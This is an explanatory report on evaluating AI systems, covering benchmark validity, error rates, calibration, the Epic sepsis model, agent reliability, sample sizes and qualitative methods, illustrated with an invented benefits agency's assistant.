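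In a discriminant check, a low correlation isn't always a good sign. Demeaning text is often hostile too, so scores unrelated to hostility would be as suspicious as scores that match it exactly. The team could test whether the metric wrongly gives high scores to replies that are hostile but demean none of the three groups.

No fixed amount of evidence makes a metric valid. Wallach and colleagues ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher, and they want evaluators to check an instrument again whenever they use it in a new setting. The invented agency could not adopt another agency's test of tax advice just because it worked well there.

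### Comparing benchmarks that share a name

The textbook check for convergent validity compares a measure with another that evaluators already trust, but in AI there is rarely one. Desai and colleagues therefore compared groups of benchmarks. They gave the same label to benchmarks whose creators described similar aims, and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 (two benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If the labels reflect what the benchmarks measure, benchmarks with the same label should agree more than benchmarks with different ones.

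Among the 39 safety benchmarks, those with the same label often agreed only weakly, so a buyer who reads "scores well on bias" learns little without knowing which benchmark the seller used. The weak agreement doesn't show that any of the benchmarks are bad, because two research teams may have defined "bias" in different but reasonable ways.

The 17 capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as strongly with rankings on benchmarks of other concepts, such as knowledge, as they did with each other. Benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more than benchmarks of the same concept, which suggests that scores partly reflect how well a model handles the format.

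We should expect some agreement between reasoning and knowledge. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the leading theory of human abilities includes a general factor to account for this. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down such expected relations before they build a test. A nomological network is the set of these relations. On this view, which goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network.

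Freiesleben prefers the 1955 account to two later ones. Denny Borsboom holds that a measure is valid only if the construct really exists and causes the scores, which is hard to establish for something like "reasoning" in a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports each interpretation and use of a score, but in Freiesleben's view this gives researchers little help in saying what they are measuring. Borsboom objects that the relations in the 1955 account are rarely enough to define a psychological term. Freiesleben replies that psychologists could test only sparse maps of these relations because people will sit only so many tests, whereas a model can take hundreds. Freiesleben seems right that models can be tested more extensively, but leaves open whether a map drawn for humans fits language models.

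An evaluator can use the idea without taking a side. The invented agency might predict that wrong refusals will be more common for benefits with complicated rules and unrelated to the time of day when staff ran the test. If refusals cluster in the afternoon, something is wrong with the test set-up. But the agency can't copy Desai and colleagues' method, because it has only two versions of its assistant. Any two metrics that give those versions different scores will have a correlation of 1 if they rank the versions in the same order and −1 if they don't. The agency has to look for patterns across its enquiries instead.

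### How often benchmark designers check

*Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of current practice. It shares its main title with the paper by Rismani and colleagues. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024. A keyword search, an AI screening step and a manual check reduced these to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts answered a long list of questions about them.

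Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. But 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of most of the papers can't tell whether a difference between models is due to chance.

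These percentages are less exact than they look. When reviewers assessed 46 of the papers a second time, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. Still, statistical testing would be rare even if the 16.0% figure were off by a lot.

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist with eight headings: define the concept, measure only that concept, choose representative test items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (models having seen the questions in training), use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a popular article by Bean, quotes an academic reviewer who called these "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". That description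 is fair, but it makes the shortcomings counted in the review harder to excuse.

The checklist is most useful for examining a particular claim. Bean and colleagues try it on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Its creators said the difficulty came from reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also need arithmetic, so the creators gave their own model a calculator. Other teams may not, so two scores can differ because of the set-up. Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals have leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of school maths, but that it is a problem when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning.

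### Who helps to define the concept

Two studies from 2026 tested what happens when the people a concept concerns help define it. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with blind and partially sighted people in the UK and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, 27 people in all. The participants discussed what makes an AI-generated picture of an object from their culture acceptable. The researchers turned their answers into yes/no criteria for six objects and asked GPT-4o to write criteria for the same objects. GPT-4o's criteria for a braille notetaker, an electronic device that blind people read by touch, required a visual display. Its criteria for a South Indian drum left out the black circle on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. Its criteria for a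 well-known style of saree were much better.

A metric can be unreliable even when its criteria are good. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the workshop criteria to 50 images of each object, and it agreed with a researcher's verdicts on 78% to 88% of them, depending on the object. These rates are weak evidence that GPT-4o applied the criteria well, because few images were acceptable. The researcher accepted 8% of the notetaker images and none of the Kerala racing boat images, while GPT-4o accepted 20% and 17%. For five of the six objects, rejecting every image would have matched the researcher's verdicts at least as often as GPT-4o did.

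In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) started from an existing expert definition of erasure, which covers speech that denies or plays down a disadvantaged group's existence, differences or suffering. In six two-hour workshops in New York, 23 participants gave examples from their own lives, sorted statements into "erasure", "harmful but not erasure" and "not harmful", and then criticised the expert definition.

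They mostly agreed with it but also found things the experts had missed. One was failing to credit a group for something it created. Another was erasure that appears only across many replies. If a chatbot asked for a love story always writes about a man and a woman, no single story erases anybody, but several participants saw erasure in the pattern. A metric that scores replies one at a time and adds up the scores would miss it. The same is true of the demeaning-text metric.

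Participants tended to approve of the definition once they saw it, so Nguyen and colleagues advise facilitators to hold it back at first and then ask directly what is missing. The participants leaned politically liberal, which matters because the concept is so contested. The researchers did not go on to build an instrument, so nobody yet knows whether the workshops would have led to better measurements.

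Workshops take time. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do some of the work. They used OpenAI's o3 model to define two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, in two ways. One method used a single detailed prompt, and the other used several AI agents to review the literature, play a panel of experts, and draft and criticise the definition. For comparison, they converted a published definition of each concept into the same format. Two experts, one for each concept, then scored all three versions from 1 to 5.

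The AI drafts scored higher than the published definitions on level of detail and ease of application. Their clarity scores were poor or mixed. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. For empathy, the single prompt's definition scored 4, the published definition 2 and the team of agents' definition 1. The main fault in the AI drafts was inconsistency. One draft defined a target group by a list of characteristics, then left some of them out of the categories that annotators would use. Another reduced emotional support to a search for phrases such as "here for you", which would be easy to count but miss most of what people mean by support.

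The test was small, both experts were co-authors, the published definitions had not been written for this format, and nobody checked whether annotators did better work with the AI drafts. Agarwal and colleagues present the drafts as a starting point for people to revise, and argue that the usual alternative is to skip the step. That argument is good for concepts that researchers have written about at length, but much weaker for the braille notetaker, because a wrong definition stated confidently may be worse than an obvious gap.

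### Whether there is time for all this

Each expert spent about 15 hours judging three versions of one definition. A developer may replace its model before a team finishes its workshops, comparisons and follow-up studies, leaving the team with results for a system that nobody uses. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that fixed benchmarks have validity problems and that evaluations designed case by case rarely scale.

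Wallach and colleagues respond to complaints about time, budget and effort, but don't directly address the point about speed. They say a team can use the four levels without consulting anyone, and that writing down its assumptions shouldn't take long if it already thinks about them. They recommend outside experts mainly for high-stakes measurements, and mainly when the team is choosing the definition or checking the results.

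Nguyen and colleagues come closer to an answer. A team can involve people deeply once, to settle the concept, and then apply the instrument automatically to each new version, because what counts as sound eligibility advice doesn't change when the agency installs a new model. "Once" is probably optimistic. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose what their models should predict, reports that evaluation teams need several rounds to make their definition and results agree. The instrument can also stop working when the system changes. If the old assistant refused people bluntly and the new one refuses them politely, a program that searches for "you do not qualify" will report a large improvement even if the new assistant refuses just as many people.

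So the definition can last for years, but the instrument needs a quick check every time. For the invented agency, four checks are cheap enough to repeat with each version:

- **Write down the definition and what it leaves out.** Liu and colleagues offer a worksheet of 20 questions that ask designers to describe, justify and support their choices. Describing and justifying takes little more than writing time. Support may require new research, so the agency can leave some of those answers blank and say so.
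- **Score some useless systems.** An assistant that tells everyone "you qualify" would pass the 2% limit, as would the one that can never tell. The agency therefore needs a second metric, such as the share of eligible people who get a correct and definite answer.
- **Plant some known errors.** Staff add ten wrong refusals in different wordings and see whether the scoring program finds them. This can also reveal plain bugs, such as an error type that the program counts but leaves out of the total.
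- **Read a sample of the answers that passed.** Version B has no recorded wrong refusals in 400. If staff read 100 of those answers and found 3 that in effect turned the person away, the true rate would be about 3%, which is over the limit.

The agency should ask claimants to review the definition again when the benefit rules change or a new group of people starts using the assistant, but it need not do so after a routine software update. It can check predictive validity only after launch, when helpline staff can record each time they correct the assistant's advice, and for which benefit. If many corrections involve benefits where the test found hardly any errors, the agency should rewrite its test enquiries before it trusts the next result.

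## Choosing numbers: error types, failure rates and sample sizes

An error count means little until somebody decides what to divide it by. Three teams could report 95%, 90% and 15% from the same test results, and all three would be right. The number of cases tested also limits how far anyone can trust the figure. This section starts with a system that answers yes or no, where both problems are easiest to see, and then turns to chatbots and agents.

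### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose the invented benefits agency adds an alert to its assistant that brings in a caseworker to take over the chat when a user seems about to lose their home. In one month 10,000 people use the assistant, and 100 of them (1%) are about to lose their home. The alert goes off for 90 of those 100 and for 495 of the other 9,900.

Evaluators set out such results in a confusion matrix, a table that compares what the system decided with what was true.

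| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to lose their home | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives (misses) | 100 |
| Not about to lose it | 495 false positives (false alarms) | 9,405 true negatives | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The usual rates divide different cells of the table by different totals:

- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right: (90 + 9,405) / 10,000 = 94.95%
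- Recall, the share of affected people the system finds: 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%
- Precision, the share of alerts that are right: 90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%
- False-positive rate, the share of unaffected people who set off an alert: 495 / (495 + 9,405) = 5%

Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". They also report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate, or 95% here.

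An alert that never went off would be right about all 9,900 unaffected people and miss all 100 affected people. Its accuracy would still be 99%, four points higher than the working alert's. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, avoids this problem. It gives the working alert 92.5% and the one that never went off 50%.

Precision is low here mainly because the problem is rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 users were about to lose their home, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 900 correct alerts and 450 false ones, and precision would be 67%. A buyer therefore can't assume that a supplier's precision figure will hold where the problem is rarer or more common.

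### How many false alarms a miss is worth

The agency can choose between the working alert and the silent one by weighting the two kinds of error, as it did with minor and severe errors. A false alarm has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of m.

- Working alert: 10m + 495
- Silent alert: 100m

The working alert is the better choice only if 90m is more than 495, which means a miss must be more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes up 15 minutes of a caseworker's time, that amounts to about 83 minutes, and most people would probably agree that finding a person who is about to be evicted is worth that much time.

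The silent alert is easy to beat, though. Suppose the developers also offer a stricter setting that finds 70 of the 100 people and raises only 99 false alarms. Its weighted error count is 30m + 99, so the original setting is better only if m is above 19.8.

The calculation also assumes that caseworkers respond to every alert. At the original setting, more than five in six alerts are false, so staff may start skipping alerts. If they skipped half at random, the agency's effective recall would be 45%, half the recall measured in testing.

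Many teams avoid the question of cost by reporting the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original setting has an F1 of 26% and the stricter one 52%. A team that picked the higher F1 would choose the stricter setting even if it believed a miss was as bad as fifty false alarms. A variant, the F-beta score, has a parameter for favouring recall, but the parameter is easy to misread. Setting beta to 2 gives each miss four times the weight of a false alarm, not twice, because the formula squares beta.

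Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that such choices are judgements about acceptable harm, even when they look technical. Their main example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app's makers advertised 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma". Accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary referral, so a developer who reports it accepts that weighting, perhaps without noticing.

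In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". The European Commission has explained that accuracy here means the ability to perform the intended task, not the statistical measure of that name. Providers must list and justify their metrics in the technical documentation, but the Act doesn't specify what a justification should contain. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards now in preparation to regulate the procedure but leave four hard choices to providers: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what result to accept.

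They also note that some ethicists object to explicit weights, because a single weight for misses implies that a patient's death can be set against the efficiency of a health service. But a hospital that refuses to name a weight still has to choose a setting, and that choice implies a range for the weight. If the benefits agency picks the original setting over the stricter one, it is acting as if a miss is more than 19.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make a similar point about teams that decline to combine their metrics, since these teams have to make the same judgement when they set a separate limit for each one. The researchers still favour reporting the metrics separately, because outsiders can then see what the developer gave up.

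The balance between precision and recall may depend on the organisation as much as on the system. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), gives the example of hiring software. An employer worried about missing strong candidates would put recall first, while one with too many unsuitable applicants would prefer precision.

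### Scores, cut-offs and calibration

Most systems of this kind give each case a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a chosen cut-off. The two settings in the example could be two cut-offs on the same score. To judge the score itself, evaluators often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen affected person has a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC covers all possible cut-offs, a hospital can't work out from it alone how many false alarms to expect at the cut-off it uses.

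Some scores are meant to be probabilities, and then calibration matters too. A system is well calibrated if events to which it assigns a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts the cases into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

Calibration error = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |observed rate − average stated confidence|

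Suppose the invented assistant gives its confidence with each of 1,000 answers. It states 90% for 800 of them, and 80% of those are right. It states 60% for the other 200, and 60% of those are right. The error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, and all of it comes from the answers users are most likely to trust.

A well-calibrated score can still fail to separate high-risk users from low-risk ones. If the eviction alert gave every user a 1% risk, its calibration would be perfect but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this ability to separate users. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so 0 is the best value. Because evictions are rare, giving everyone a 1% risk would produce a Brier score of 0.0099, which seems excellent. Evaluators should therefore compare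 a Brier score with the one they would get by giving every user the overall rate.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from its own studies at three sites.

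*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an independent test published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, covered 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, it flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709. Its recall was therefore 33% and its precision 12%.

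The same figures imply an accuracy of about 80%, while a model that never raised an alert would have reached 93%. On the reasoning above, the alerts were worth having only if a miss was more than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems easy to defend for sepsis, but doctors had already spotted most of the patients the model found. Only 183 of the correct alerts concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. If only those 183 count as gains and all other alerts count as false alarms, the break-even ratio rises to about 37.

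Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had chosen a low cut-off suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases. A higher cut-off would probably have improved precision, but it would also have lowered recall, which was already only 33%. The cut-off can't explain the AUROC either, because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

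A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers counted different things. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the billing codes it used to define sepsis were imprecise and had little clinical meaning. Later studies supported the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three of them and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

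The 2021 result no longer applies to hospitals that have upgraded to Epic's second version, released in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the cut-off at each site to give 60% recall.

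| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cut-off needed for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14% on the same visits, so the new one is clearly better. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

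MetroHealth has the highest AUROC in the table and the lowest false-positive rate, but its alerts are correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The last row shows why copying another hospital's settings is risky. A cut-off of 37 finds 60% of cases at Emory but would find a smaller share in Michigan.

Precision also depends on what counts as one case. The figures in the table treat a whole visit as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues measured how often sepsis followed within four hours of a high score, precision fell to between 2% and 4%. This lower range is closer to what a nurse who has to answer each alert will experience, while a manager who uses the model to draw up a watch list of patients needs the per-visit figures.

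On Epic's advice, the researchers left out of these rates people who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower recall from 60% to about 42%. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small. They did not test whether the model saves lives.

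### Failure rates for chatbots and agents

A sepsis model gives one kind of answer, which is right or wrong. A chatbot can fail in many ways, and an agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions, may get a different result on each attempt. After defining a failure for each risk, evaluators also have to decide how many attempts matter.

Suppose an agent completes a task in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. Over five runs, it has a 32.8% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding every time and a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of succeeding at least once. Researchers call the first figure pass^k ("pass hat k") and the second pass@k, where k is the number of runs.

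The 99.97% figure is relevant to a programmer who can test five attempts at a piece of code and keep one that works. The 32.8% figure is more relevant to a customer-service agent that handles the same kind of refund all day, since every customer gets a single attempt. The number of attempts also matters for misuse. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99 to the power 100) of getting at least one. Reporting the model as "99% safe" describes the risk from a single attempt, not from an attacker who can keep trying.

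All these figures assume that results are independent from run to run, which is often untrue. Two agents could both succeed in 80% of runs on a set of 100 tasks but fail in different ways. A predictable agent might always complete the same 80 tasks and always fail the other 20, while an erratic one has an 80% chance of success on every task. For a task picked at random, the predictable agent has an 80% chance of succeeding five times out of five, and the erratic one has a 32.8% chance. A company can keep the predictable agent away from the 20 tasks it can't do, but it can't do the same with the erratic agent, which could fail on any task.

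### Reliability as an objective of its own

Researchers at Princeton University have argued to NIST that evaluators should test an agent's reliability separately from its capability, mainly because two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in reliability. Reliability here is a quality of the system, not of the measurement.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means getting the same result when the agent repeats a task. Robustness means coping with reworded instructions, changed data formats and broken tools. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures are rare and mild.

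They define twelve metrics for these parts. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, calculate (2p − 1)² from the task's success rate p, and average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The predictable agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. With only five runs per task, chance raises the erratic agent's expected score to about 0.49, so agents can be compared fairly only if they were tested with the same number of runs. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the metric is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

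Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. One benchmark has 165 research tasks for a general assistant, and the other simulates airline customer service. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled simulated tool failures well but did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Calibration improved, but on the research tasks the newest models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures.

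The evidence covers two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The customer-service results use only 26 of the original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Such errors especially distort measures of calibration, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Organisations still need to consider reliability as agents become more capable. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but one that succeeds 80% or 90% of the time may not be. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) distinguishes between agents whose work a person checks and agents that act alone. An accuracy of 90% may be enough for the first use but too low for the second.

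The January 2026 draft they were commenting on sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks in three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the Princeton comment, the draft presents the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they want reports to show how results vary from run to run and how severe the worst failures are.

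Severity needs to be considered separately from failure rate because most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes. The paper recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, since the final result may look fine even after a dangerous step. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

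### Confidence intervals

Every rate so far came from a limited number of cases, and another batch would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses how different. If the agency repeated its test many times with fresh enquiries and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate p from n independent cases, the simplest formula is

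p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the agency's first test, the assistant wrongly refused 15 of 500 eligible people. The formula gives an interval of 1.5% to 4.5% around the measured rate of 3%. The 2% pass limit lies inside that interval, so the failed test doesn't prove that the true rate was above the limit. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 2% would fail such a test about four times in ten, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass more than one time in ten. Whoever sets the limit should therefore say whether it applies to the measured rate or to the upper end of the interval. The second rule is stricter and requires more enquiries.

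Sample size also matters to the agency's choice between its two repaired versions. In 2,000 enquiries each, version A made 40 minor errors and version B made 80. The difference is 2 percentage points, give or take 1.1, so B almost certainly does make more minor errors. The argument for B was that it made no severe errors while A made two, but this gives almost no evidence about which version is safer. If both versions were equally prone to severe errors and there were two in all, A would make both of them one time in four.

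More testing could settle the question, but the agency would need about 47,000 enquiries for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between severe-error rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

### What zero failures can prove

The simple formula does not work when there are no failures. Version B made no severe errors in 2,000 answers, so the formula gives 0% ± 0, which wrongly implies that the version could never make one.

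A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 / n. This is the rule of three, which gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence.

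Version B's 2,000 clean enquiries show only that its severe-error rate is probably below 3 / 2,000, or 0.15%. At 10,000 enquiries a month, that could still mean up to 15 severe errors a month. There is less evidence on wrong refusals, because only 400 of the enquiries came from eligible people, so the upper limit for their rate is 3 / 400, or 0.75%.

To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the agency needs about 3,000 tests with no failures. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 tests, and two raise it to about 6,300. The agency should fix the number of tests in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will sometimes pass by luck. The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A version with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the target, would get through 3,000 tests without failure only 22% of the time.

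The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the scoring catches every failure. If staff write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times, the resulting 3,000 enquiries may give little more information than the original 30. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a similar problem with skin photographs, several of which may show the same patient. If the scoring program finds only 80% of severe errors, version B's limit rises from 0.15% to about 0.19%.

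Counting failures before launch is impractical for very rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take 3 billion flight hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers in such fields also have to study how each part could fail and what would limit the damage.

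### The questions as a sample

The rule of three treats test enquiries as a sample from all the enquiries that people might send. Reports on AI benchmarks often leave unclear whether they treat the benchmark questions as a sample too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators tend to confuse the two.

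The two averages may be almost the same, but their uncertainty differs. Suppose the predictable and erratic agents each attempt 100 tasks five times. The predictable agent's average on those exact tasks is certain, because it would get 80% every time. As an estimate for all similar tasks, its 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and more runs of the same 100 tasks wouldn't reduce it. The erratic agent's standard error is 1.8 points for both averages, and more runs would reduce it. Repeating tasks therefore reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the system's own inconsistency, and evaluators need new tasks to reduce the rest.

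Keller and colleagues recommend estimating both parts with a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields. In a simple version, the probability p that a given AI model answers a given question correctly satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

and the analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions. They tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

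NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says that the common shortcut of averaging all questions and dividing the standard deviation by √n gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test. For generalised accuracy, which extends to similar questions, the shortcut's intervals are valid but wider than the mixed model's. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a model's lead on a leaderboard may be real for those questions but not hold for similar ones.

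The method can also reveal differences between tasks with similar average scores. Models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. They tended to get a given table problem always right or always wrong, but were more likely to change their answers to the logic problems between runs. Adding more table problems would therefore improve the estimate for that task, while repeated runs would help more with the logic estimate.

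On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. An agency that tests mainly the enquiries its caseworkers consider hard could easily miss the ones its assistant gets wrong.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions and can mislead if those assumptions are wrong, though NIST points out that analysts can check some of them. The invented agency has only two versions to compare and wants to know about future enquiries, so it can keep to the simple average and spend the money on writing more enquiries.

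## Qualitative measures and how to make them reliable

With more test enquiries, the invented agency could estimate more precisely how often its assistant wrongly refuses people. But to learn why people give up afterwards, or whether the assistant harms anyone in a way that no enquiry covers, evaluators have to read conversations, watch people and ask them questions.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to read a scenario about a patient, list the conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do. Three language models, given the full scenario on their own, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

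The numbers show that something went wrong between the models and the people, but not what. So the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed, and in only 7 of those 16 did the user mention more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one got the advice to seek emergency care while the other got the advice to lie down in a dark room. A developer who wanted to raise the 34.5% might have started with the model's medical knowledge, when getting it to ask follow-up questions would probably have helped more. (All three models are old by now, and newer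 ones may already ask better questions.)

### What each method is good for

| Method | What evaluators get | Risks it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | People's accounts of what happened and why they acted as they did | Harm that follows a conversation, such as giving up a claim | People forget, or tidy up their reasons |
| Observation of users | A record of what people do with the system | Misunderstandings that users don't notice themselves | People take more care when someone is watching |
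| Think-aloud sessions, where users say what they are thinking as they go | The point at which a message misleads someone | Unclear wording, or too much trust in an answer | Talking slows people down, so they may read more closely than usual |
| Expert case review | A specialist's verdict on a whole case, with reasons | Errors that a lay person would miss | Experts may disagree |
| Open-ended red teaming, where testers attack the system without a fixed script | Examples of failures and ways to cause them | Misuse and unexpected behaviour | Results depend on the testers' skill and imagination |
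| Coding of complaints and incidents | The kinds of harm that people report | Harm that nobody listed before launch | Many people never complain |

A count covers only the failures it was set up to record. Suppose a claimant tells the invented agency's interviewer that she asked the assistant about benefits for people leaving a violent partner, and that her partner later read the conversation on the family computer. The agency has no metric for this risk because nobody had thought of it. It can now add the risk to its register and consider a button that clears the chat. A framework for UK public bodies, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, makes searching for such "unknown unknowns" one of its testing principles. A system can also harm the staff who run it, and the Australian Government's *Define success criteria* includes staff well-being among its qualitative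 measures.

### Collecting and coding the material

Evaluators usually choose participants purposively, picking people who are likely to show them different things. If 5% of the agency's users rely on a screen reader, a random sample of 12 users has a 54% chance of including none of them (0.95¹²). The agency therefore invites two people who use screen readers, two with limited English, two whose income changes every week, and so on.

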